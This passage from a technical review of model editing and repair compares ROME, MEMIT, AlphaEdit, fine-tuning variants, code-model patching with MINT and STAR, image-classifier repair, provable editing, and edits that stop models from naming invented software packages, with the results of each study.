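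Gupta and colleagues called these "disabling edits". Each one also ruined the model when applied first, so accumulated damage was not the cause. On average, a disabling edit moved the edited layer's weights about 400 times as far as a normal edit did. These are probably the same single-edit collapses that researchers later traced mainly to inconsistent keys in ROME's code. Since about one CounterFact edit in 260 ruined GPT-J on its own, a random sequence should usually include a disabling edit within the first few hundred. ROME's sudden phase may therefore be due more to a programming mistake than to the number of edits.

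That explanation doesn't cover the gradual phase, or MEMIT. When Gupta and colleagues applied MEMIT to GPT-J one edit at a time, the model forgot about a third as many earlier facts as it did with ROME, but it still collapsed after about 1,400 edits. The edit that triggered this collapse didn't cause one when they made it before any others, so in this case the earlier edits mattered. With both methods, the weights of the edited layers moved steadily away from their original values, and then the distance suddenly jumped. Gupta and colleagues suggest that an edited layer eventually becomes incompatible with the unedited layers, which were trained to work with its original output.

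Gu and colleagues tested four editors on GPT-2 XL and two LLaMA models with 7 billion weights each, using eight tasks that included school mathematics, summarisation and dialogue. Scores fluctuated and drifted downwards over sequences of ROME edits. A single edit with the knowledge-neuron method brought them close to zero.

Gu and colleagues attribute the loss of general ability to updates that change the weights too much, and propose a filter called RECT. It keeps the entries of an update that are largest relative to the weights they would change, and sets the rest to zero. They report that filtering the updates preserved more of the models' general ability and kept over 94% of the editing performance.

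### Distorted representations

Neither study explains why an edit about one subject would harm reasoning about others. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) looked for a mechanism in a small artificial world. Its 2,048 entities are arranged in three circles, each containing all of them in a different order. Facts take the form "the entity two places clockwise from 5 in circle I is 9". A two-layer transformer trained on such facts recalled at least 93.7% of them in every circle. It also answered questions that combined two relations it had never seen together, with 79% to 94% accuracy.

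The model's internal vectors for the entities formed a ring in the same order as the circle. Nishi and colleagues then edited facts with ROME and measured how much the ring was distorted. Let D be the table of distances between every pair of entity vectors in the original model and D′ the same table after the edit. The distortion is

R = ‖D′ − D‖ / ‖D‖

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Across edits, greater distortion went with a greater loss of accuracy, and a straight-line fit explained about 90% of the variation.

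The damage also depended on how far a false edit moved the answer around the circle. Moving it one place lowered recall of facts that ROME was supposed to preserve by only 1.9 points. Moving it two places caused about 12 times as much distortion and lowered recall by 66.7 points. Even edits that corrected the model's own mistakes lowered recall by about 22 points. The model had learned the facts as a single structure, and ROME distorted that structure to move one entity.

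Nishi and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion weights that represents the months of the year as a ring. They made 36 false edits with MEMIT, in batches of four. For example, they changed the model's answer for the month eight months after January from September to August, July or June. The further the edits moved the answers, the more the ring deformed and the worse the model did on a broad exam.

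This is a plausible account of how damage spreads, though Nishi and colleagues don't claim to have proved it. All 36 edits contradicted the same well-learned structure, and editing facts about 36 unrelated people would probably distort any one structure less. The effect may also be larger than usual because the small transformer had only two layers to store everything in.

### AlphaEdit

If edits do harm by changing the outputs for old keys, one remedy is to forbid such changes. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, allow an update to act only along directions that old keys hardly use. Their method modifies MEMIT as follows:

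1. It collects the keys K₀ of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and computes K₀K₀ᵀ.
2. It splits this matrix into perpendicular directions (eigenvectors), each with a number (eigenvalue) that measures how strongly the old keys use it.
3. It keeps the directions whose eigenvalue is below 0.01, puts them in the columns of a matrix Û, and computes P = ÛÛᵀ. Multiplying a vector by P removes everything except its component along these little-used directions.
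4. It replaces the weight change Δ with ΔP. If the old keys don't use the remaining directions at all, then PK₀ = 0 and (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀, so their outputs stay exactly the same.

Because the projection protects the old keys, the method needs no separate term for them. It minimises

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPK_p‖²

The first term is the error on the new facts, with keys K₁ and values V₁. The second keeps the update small. The third protects earlier edits, whose keys are K_p. With R = V₁ − WK₁, the solution is

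Δ_AlphaEdit = R K₁ᵀP (K_pK_pᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

while MEMIT's formula for a sequence of edits is

Δ_MEMIT = R K₁ᵀ (K_pK_pᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ + K₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹

For a first edit with a single key k\*, AlphaEdit's formula reduces to

Δ = r (Pk\*)ᵀ / (1 + ‖Pk\*‖²)

ROME uses C⁻¹k\* where this formula uses Pk\*, so ROME gives less weight to common directions, while AlphaEdit removes them. Suppose that in the small example the old keys never use the second direction. Then Pk\* is (0, 1), and the second row of the update is (0, 0.5). The output for the common key (1, 0) stays exactly the same, but the output for the edited key is (1, 1.5) instead of (1, 2). This shortfall comes from the penalty on large updates, and it shrinks as Pk\* gets longer.

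Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits in sequence to Llama 3 and scored them in the same way as the ROME paper.

| Method | Edited statement | Paraphrases | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 83.3% | 67.8% | 46.6% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| RECT | 66.1% | 63.6% | 61.4% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |

AlphaEdit did best on all three measures with only one extra line of code, but accuracy on neighbours still fell by more than 21 points. Its advantage depends on the model, since on GPT-J plain MEMIT already scored 98.6% on edited statements and 95.5% on paraphrases.

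In practice, the guarantee is only approximate. Eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so Fang and colleagues need a threshold, and old outputs change slightly with every edit. The protection also covers only directions that appear in the sample of old keys. In Kwon and colleagues' test on Qwen3-8B, a Wikipedia sample did not protect mathematical ability. The number of free directions also limits how many edits the layer can hold. If 1,000 directions are free, the layer can give exact new values to at most 1,000 independent keys, after which it can no longer store both new and earlier edits exactly.

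In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) made 3,000 zsRE edits to three models and let each model write its answers freely. With AlphaEdit, Llama 3 gave the new answer 64.5% of the time and kept most of its general ability. Mistral-7B gave it 3.3% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 2.7%, and both lost most of their general ability. The results for RECT on zsRE with Llama 3 also differ sharply between the two papers: it succeeded on 86% of edits in Fang and colleagues' test and on almost none in the later one. Stricter scoring can't explain all of the difference, because the model's general ability also collapsed in the later test. Results for long sequences of edits evidently depend a great deal on the model and on how the experimenters run the edits.

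### Fine-tuning reconsidered

Fine-tuning had long been the weak baseline that new editors beat. *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (2024) showed that, with two small changes, fine-tuning matched or beat specialised editors on large batches of edits. One of the changes was to train only on the words of the new answer.

Yang and colleagues attributed part of fine-tuning's poor record in model editing to how researchers had run it. Most had trained on one edit until the model learned it, then moved to the next without revisiting earlier ones. Yang and colleagues call this depth-first training. Ordinary fine-tuning is breadth-first because it makes several passes through all the examples.

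Depth-first and breadth-first training gave different results on 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama 3, using the same fine-tuning method. After depth-first training, the model gave the new answer for 96% of the last 200 edits but only 51% of the first 200. After five breadth-first passes, it did so for at least 97% of every group of 200. On Mistral, switching to breadth-first training raised overall success from 41.1% to 100%. The switch did not help one common fine-tuning baseline, which stayed at zero because it trained only on the last token of each answer.

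Training on several edits per gradient step then reduced the damage to general ability. Yang and colleagues also tried editing Llama 3 in 160 places, covering different parts of all 32 layers. Nearly all gave close to perfect success on the edited questions, which agrees with Hase and colleagues' finding that edits can work in many layers. The choice of place had more effect on paraphrases and general ability. Changing one MLP matrix in a late layer was usually safe, whereas fine-tuning the whole model did badly.

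They call the resulting method LocFT-BF. The table compares it with other editors after 3,000 zsRE edits. Each cell gives the success rate on edited questions, followed by average accuracy on five general tests, both in per cent. UltraEdit is a 2025 editor that needs no training in advance.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – / 57.3 | – / 44.8 | – / 58.5 |
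| MEMIT | 26.2 / 25.7 | 24.3 / 18.1 | 39.6 / 47.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5 / 54.7 | 3.3 / 15.1 | 2.7 / 16.3 |
| RLEdit | 66.7 / 57.4 | 26.1 / 21.3 | 54.6 / 60.7 |
| UltraEdit | 34.9 / 55.9 | 40.4 / 44.2 | 40.1 / 59.3 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.0 / 57.0 | 98.9 / 42.7 | 98.9 / 59.1 |

Besides LocFT-BF, only RLEdit and UltraEdit stayed usable enough for Yang and colleagues to test on longer sequences of edits. With both, the models' general ability fell sharply beyond 20,000 edits. LocFT-BF continued to 100,000 edits, and on Qwen2.5-72B, which has 72 billion weights, it succeeded on 99.8% of them. That model's general accuracy fell only from 64.8% to 62.5%. Most earlier tests had stopped at about 3,000 edits and at models with 7 or 8 billion weights.

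These are the best results so far for making many edits, but breadth-first training partly avoids the sequential problem instead of solving it, because it has to keep every earlier edit and retrain on all of them whenever new ones arrive. On Llama 3, LocFT-BF takes about 0.27 seconds per edit, so one run over 3,000 edits takes under 15 minutes. If the time grows in proportion to the number of edits, retraining after every edit would take about two weeks in total, but retraining after every 100 would take about three and a half hours. Retraining every 100 edits is practical for most purposes, which makes a strictly sequential editor hard to justify.

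LocFT-BF's generality is less impressive. It answered 50% to 76% of paraphrases correctly on zsRE but only 12% to 40% on CounterFact, where MEMIT did better on two of the three models. Yang and colleagues say that adding random text before the training prompts, as MEMIT does, closes this gap. Their main comparison does not test neighbouring facts, so it could miss changed answers about similar subjects.

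Fine-tuning does not win on every task, either. In *Editing Common Sense in Transformers*, Gupta, Mondal and colleagues (2023) corrected GPT-2 models that misjudged whether statements such as "soil absorbs oil" were plausible. They adapted MEMIT to edit at the verb or object as well as the subject. On GPT-2 XL, the adapted method beat fine-tuning on two datasets by about 11 points of F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms. They tuned the number of passes and the batch size for fine-tuning, so depth-first training does not explain the gap.

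### Sudden damage in a 2026 test

Newer methods can still fail abruptly. In *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) edited OLMo-7B to stop it reproducing passages of its training text, rather than to change facts. For each passage, their method changes the output vectors (columns of W₂) of at most five neurons. They applied the same 100 edits in three different orders without resetting the model.

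After 50 edits, perplexity on ordinary text had risen by an average of 1.3 from 16.6. After 100 edits, it had risen by an average of 52.9, and accuracy on two of three tests had fallen by about 15 points. The rise after 100 edits depended heavily on the order of edits: it was 1.5 with one order and 107.7 with another. REVS, an older method, made about 75 times as many weight changes per passage but raised perplexity by only 2.1 after 100 edits, though it left more passages recoverable. The number of weights changed is therefore a poor guide to the damage, as is a test that stops after 50 edits or uses only one order.

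All these language-model experiments used research copies of openly available models. Yang and colleagues describe their 100,000-edit test as industrial in scale, but the edits came from a benchmark, and nobody was relying on the model at the time. The experiments therefore don't show whether any developer maintains a deployed model this way. A developer who wanted to would need to test inputs similar to each edited one, recheck old edits after every update, and keep a copy of the weights to restore if an edit ruined the model.

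## Software-engineering repair applied to language models

Programmers now use language models to write code, and the models make recurring mistakes. When asked for SciPy's function for Manhattan distance, for example, the code model CodeGen writes `distance.manhattan()`, which doesn't exist. The right name is `distance.cityblock()`. An engineer can correct every program that contains this mistake, or repair the model once. Gu, Aleti and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron Patching*, took the second approach with a method called MINT, or MENT in some versions. (This is a different Gu from the one who proposed the RECT filter.)

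### Patching one neuron

MINT treats a mistake as a single wrong token, meaning that the model's most probable next token differs from the one in a reference answer. It works on the columns of W₂, the second matrix of an MLP, where each column belongs to one neuron. For each wrong token, MINT proceeds as follows:

1. It scores the neurons by combining their activations with their gradients, and keeps the ten with the highest scores.
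2. It computes a direction s that leads from the wrong token to the right one. The model's last matrix turns its final vector into a score for every token. The pseudoinverse of that matrix (a substitute for an inverse) gives a vector for each token, and s is the right token's vector minus the wrong token's, rescaled.
3. For each of the ten neurons, it computes a new column r′ = (r + αs) / (1 + α), where r is the old column. It chooses α to make the right token as probable as possible.
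4. It tries out the ten patches and applies the one that helps most. If the right token still doesn't come first, it patches another neuron. After five neurons it gives up and restores the original weights.

The new column is a weighted average. With α = 0.5, it is two-thirds old column and one-third s.

Gu and colleagues tested the patches because the neurons that contribute most to a mistake may not be the best ones to change. A variant that scored neurons at random still corrected the wrong tokens consistently, but its corrections almost never extended to related prompts. In this test, localisation mattered more for generality than for reliability.

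Changing one column is also a rank-one update. If aᵢ is the neuron's activation, the layer's output changes by (r′ − r)aᵢ on every input. ROME spreads its change over many neurons and uses C to protect common inputs. MINT has no such protection, so its side effects depend on which other inputs activate the chosen neuron.

The table shows the percentage of tokens that matched the reference answer for StarCoder2-3B, a code model with 3 billion weights.

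| Task | Unedited | Knowledge neurons | MINT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 81.0 | 82.8 | 93.5 |
| Assembly code | 92.2 | 92.6 | 98.3 |
| Shell commands | 61.9 | 65.3 | 86.1 |

MINT usually needed one neuron per corrected token and between 12 and 32 seconds. But these scores come from the snippets it had just repaired, so they measure only reliability. The comparison is also weak because the only other editing method tested was the knowledge-neuron method, which had already done badly on CounterFact. Gu and colleagues did not run ROME or MEMIT because both need a named subject.

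To test generality and locality, they built a benchmark of 450 examples in 15 groups. A repair might replace `return` with `yield`, or `abs` with `max`, and the model should then make the same replacement in the rest of the group but nowhere else. Accuracy on related examples rose by 67.5 points for CodeGen, 47.6 for StarCoder2 and 27.3 for CodeLlama. On unrelated examples, where accuracy should have stayed the same, it changed by 15.6, 5.8 and 5.3 points, respectively. These replacements resemble CounterFact's false facts more than real bug fixes, since repairing a model doesn't change whether a program should compute an absolute value.

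### From one neuron to many

The same four researchers replaced MINT with STAR, which changes many neurons together and can correct several mistakes at once. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Semantic-based Optimization Approach for Repairing LLMs*, start from the vector a that enters W₂ and look for a weight change D that produces the wanted direction, so that Da = s. For a single input, the smallest solution is

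D = s aᵀ / (a · a)

This is ROME's formula with the identity matrix in place of C and s in place of the missing value that ROME finds by gradient descent. Gu and colleagues call their formula novel and don't connect it with ROME.

STAR doesn't apply D directly. It uses the size of each entry of D as a step length, and the sign of the gradient G as the direction:

W₂ ← W₂ − η |D| ⊙ sign(G)

where η is a constant. To limit side effects, it can restrict the change to the layers whose removal affects the loss most, and to the highest-scoring neurons in them.

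The table gives the percentage of matching tokens on the Python task. Gradient descent here means ordinary training of the same matrices.

| Model | Unedited | MINT | STAR, one at a time | Gradient descent, batch | STAR, batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 76.6 | 82.5 | 94.7 | 90.9 | 94.9 |
| StarCoder2-7B | 80.8 | 89.3 | 89.4 | 95.1 | 99.3 |
| OpenCoder-8B | 71.3 | 79.8 | 95.0 | 99.7 | 99.7 |

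STAR performed much better than MINT on two models and matched it on the third. Gradient descent matched STAR on OpenCoder and was faster, taking 0.36 seconds per mistake compared with STAR's 0.64.

The side effects varied even more between models. Each cell below gives a generality score followed by a locality score, both from 0 to 1, with higher being better.

| Model | MINT | Gradient descent | STAR |
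|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 0.01 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.04 | 0.93 / 0.11 |
| StarCoder2-7B | 0.00 / 1.00 | 0.96 / 0.34 | 0.93 / 0.68 |
| OpenCoder-8B | 0.00 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 0.53 | 0.38 / 0.89 |

STAR combined good generality with reasonable locality only on StarCoder2. On CodeLlama, it affected unrelated examples almost as much as related ones. MINT's scores are puzzling because the 2023 paper reported a generality score of 0.30 for it on the same CodeLlama model and benchmark. The 2025 experiments limited the size of every update, which may have made MINT's single-neuron patches too weak to affect other prompts.

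### Whether classifier repair transfers

Gu and colleagues argue that repair methods for classifiers cannot be used on language models, because the networks differ in structure and scale and because those methods mostly correct labels rather than generated text. They consider model editing similar in method but different in focus, since it deals with facts and needs an additional body of text. STAR's formula supports the claim of similarity. The claim about classifier repair is harder to judge, but a 2026 experiment tests the part about structure.

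Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *REPTRAN*, repaired a Vision Transformer, an image classifier made of the same kind of blocks as a language model. Their method, RepTran, changes weights in the MLP of the last block. It keeps Arachne's two scores for each weight, forward impact and gradient, and multiplies both by a new score for the neuron that the weight connects to:

neuron score = V × A

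A is the neuron's average activation on misclassified images. V is the difference between two sums, one for correctly classified images and one for misclassified images, each adding up the absolute values of the neuron's variance and its covariances with the other neurons. Both factors range from 0 to 1, so a neuron scores highly only if it is active on misclassified images and also varies differently on them. RepTran averages the two modified scores and selects the 472 highest-ranking weights, or 0.01% of the MLP.

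RepTran also takes its search from Arachne, using differential evolution with the same settings as Arachne's revised version. Differential evolution repeatedly combines candidate patches into new ones and keeps those with better fitness. RepTran's fitness function scores each image 1 if the predicted label is right and 1 / (1 + loss) if it is wrong. It averages the scores separately over correct and misclassified images, then gives the average for misclassified images ten times the weight.

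Ishimoto and colleagues built 18 repair tasks from two image datasets, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. Each task targeted one kind of mistake, such as mistaking one class for another. The table gives average results on images not used in the repair.

| Method | Weights changed | Target errors corrected | Correct answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepTran | 472 | 74.7% | 1.5% |
| Arachne | 11 on average | 17.1% | 0.2% |
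| Random choice | 472 | 8.3% | 0.2% |
| Random choice | 11 | 0.5% | 0.0% |

Ishimoto and colleagues call the trade-off reasonable, but the two percentages refer to groups of very different sizes. In its best case, RepTran corrected 20 of 21 target images and broke about 80 others. In its most damaging case, it corrected about 12 of 13 and broke about 490. The patches may also have corrected errors outside the target group, but the study didn't measure this.

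Arachne did poorly mostly because it changed so few weights. When Ishimoto and colleagues let it select as many as RepTran, the difference almost disappeared. On a score that combines repairs and breaks, RepTran reached 0.914 on CIFAR-100 and 0.814 on Tiny-ImageNet, while the enlarged Arachne reached 0.908 and 0.811. With 944 weights, Arachne was slightly ahead. The two methods usually chose quite different weights, so the same repair could again be made in several places, but randomly chosen weights still did far worse.

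The transformer architecture therefore didn't greatly hinder classifier repair. The experiment doesn't show whether the same is true for text generation, because a Vision Transformer chooses from a fixed list of labels. Ishimoto and colleagues also don't establish whether the search could finish in a practical time on a model with billions of weights.

They also compared RepTran with fine-tuning the same MLP. Fine-tuning corrected 10% more of the target errors in relative terms, broke 20% more correct answers, and took 84% less time on average. They didn't try MEND or ROME. MEND must first be trained on example edits, and ROME requires a prompt with a subject and a relation, whereas a repair task consists of many misclassified images. But ROME's mathematics doesn't require a subject, since Santurkar and colleagues had already applied the method ROME is based on to image classifiers, using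 only pairs of internal vectors.

### Provable editing

The group behind provable repair used "repair" in the titles of its 2021 and 2023 papers. In 2024 it changed the word. Tao and Thakur (2024), in *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation*, use "editing" for any weight change that makes a network satisfy a stated property, whether during training or afterwards, and treat repair as one use of it. Fu (2024), in *Neural network editing*, a doctoral thesis by one of the inventors of REASSURE, adopts the same word. Tao and Thakur's account of related work mentions no editors of facts, however, so the shared name doesn't indicate a shared method. (It does dispute REASSURE's guarantees, on the grounds that Tao and colleagues had shown the method to be unsound and incomplete.)

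The repair method PREPARED guarantees that every input in a region produces an output in a permitted range. Earlier provable repair methods had to list the corners of the region, which is impossible when the network has many inputs. PREPARED instead calculates upper and lower bounds on each layer's output, treating the new weights as unknowns.

A network computes ReLU(wx) with w = 1, and its output must not exceed 2 for any x between 1 and 3. For a new weight w, the largest value v of wx satisfies v ≥ w and v ≥ 3w, and the largest output y satisfies y ≥ v and y ≥ 0. These inequalities and y ≤ 2 are all linear. Together they require 3w ≤ 2, so the smallest change lowers w from 1 to 2/3.

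In a deeper network, editing the weights of two layers would multiply unknown weights together, which is not linear. PREPARED therefore changes the weights of one layer and only the biases of later layers. Its bounds are also conservative, so the solver may find no edit even when one exists, but in return the method runs in polynomial time.

Tao and Thakur tested PREPARED on 423 cases from a competition for verification programs, each consisting of a network and a property that it violated. PREPARED corrected all of them, each within 45 seconds. Fine-tuning, with a verifier to check the result, corrected 185 within a ten-minute limit. On an image classifier with 17.2 million weights, PREPARED guaranteed that 50 foggy photographs would be labeled correctly even if every pixel changed slightly. This repair took 88 seconds and lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 79.2% to 75.3%.

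PREPARED also edited a 12-layer BERT model that judges the sentiment of sentences. The edited model had to keep the right answer when any of the numbers representing a sentence changed by up to 0.0001. A verifier could prove this for 60 of the 66 test sentences before the edit and for all 66 after it. The edit took 16 minutes and reduced accuracy from 84.1% to 83.5%. With changes of up to 0.0005, the verifier could handle only 26 sentences, and PREPARED secured all of them.

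This proves generality, but only within a neighbourhood of nearly identical numbers. A paraphrase uses different words, so it will usually fall outside that neighbourhood. Tao and Thakur acknowledge that for a chatbot it may be hard to write down the property at all. *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao and Thakur, 2025) later extends provable editing to larger language models, Llama 3 and Qwen 3, but with a different kind of property. It enforces constraints on the models' integrated gradients, which measure how much each part of the input contributes to an answer, rather than on the answer itself.

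### Invented software packages

Some properties of generated text are easy to state and check, such as whether the software packages it names exist. When programmers ask a language model which packages to install, it often invents names. An attacker can register a malicious package under an invented name and wait for someone to install it. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) edits models to stop them from inventing packages. Its check looks up each name in PyPI, the public index of Python packages, and accepts it only if the package had a release before the model's training data ended. The date requirement excludes invented names that attackers registered later.

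This task doesn't fit the usual form of a factual edit. The prompt describes a programming problem and has no subject, many answers are acceptable, and one reply can mix real packages with invented ones. The method, BOUND, first measures how strongly the model prefers the invented names to the real ones. It then uses gradients to find the five weight matrices that affect this preference most, in attention as well as in MLPs. To each it adds a LoRA, which it trains to minimise a sum of three losses:

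- −log p for lists of the real packages, which keeps the model recommending them
- −log(1 − p) for each invented name, which is about 0.69 when the name has a probability of 0.5 and close to zero when the name is very unlikely
- the KL divergence from the original model on the original prompt and on prompts about real packages

Liu and colleagues edited three models with 7 to 8 billion weights each, using 50 prompts at a time. For each prompt, a model had named an invented package in more than half of its replies. The table gives averages over the three models on prompts not used in the edit.

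| Method | Named packages that were invented | Replies with at least one real package |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 44.2% | 80.5% |
| BOUND | 15.3% | 82.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | 27.5% | 78.9% |
| MEMIT | 41.4% | 80.6% |
| ROME | 31.5% | 22.0% |

MEMIT changed very little, while ROME mostly stopped the models from naming real packages. After ROME edits, only 1.5% of Llama's replies contained a real package. Liu and colleagues had to give ROME and MEMIT a list of packages as the "new fact", which neither method was built for. The result supports the view that fact editors have a different focus, at least when used with their original objective.

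BOUND's localisation helped, but less than its losses did. In a smaller test, choosing five matrices at random raised the share of invented packages from 15.1% to 21.5%, while removing the loss on invented names raised it to 56.5%. BOUND also helped less when the models wrote whole programs instead of recommending packages, reducing the share of invented packages only from 26.2% to 22.8%.

### Tests as the specification

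Engineers can check a package index to confirm that a package exists, but not that it suits the task. They can also run generated code against tests, which any working program will pass. MINT and STAR instead compare the model's tokens with a single reference answer, so they can count acceptable code as a mistake.

MINT patches a model to match a reference answer, so it can also change choices that were not wrong. In one of its own examples, the request was for the first record in a database table, and the reference answer begins `Entry.objects.filter()`. StarCoder2 used `all` instead of `filter`. With no conditions in the brackets, the two return the same records, but MINT patched the model until it wrote `filter`. In another example, the request was to submit a job to "multiple nodes". The model's answer specified two nodes and the reference specified three, so MINT changed that as well.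 Both answers also contained real errors. The first had broken brackets, and the second began with `qbatch` instead of `sbatch`. A suitable test would have rejected the answers for those errors, but it would not have required `filter` or three nodes.

Tests can also settle questions that are hard to settle when an edit concerns a fact. People may disagree about which other answers should change after an edit about a person, but if a library renames a function, a program that calls it either runs or fails, however the programmer phrased the request. Engineers can also measure locality by running existing tests before and after the edit. Liu and colleagues did this with HumanEval, a collection of programming problems with tests. After editing with BOUND, the share of problems solved at the first attempt fell by about 1.4 percentage points for two models and rose by 0.6 for the third.

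Tests have gaps too. They cover only the cases somebody thought of, so a program can pass them and still be wrong. They also return only a pass or a fail, which gives an editor no gradient to follow. A search like Arachne's doesn't need a gradient, because its fitness function could count passed tests instead of corrected images. But a hundred particles moving for a hundred rounds produce 10,000 candidate patches, and testing each on 50 prompts would mean generating and running half a million programs. BOUND's procedure suggests using less computation by having the unedited model answer each prompt several times, checking the answers automatically, and training the edit on those that pass and against those that fail.
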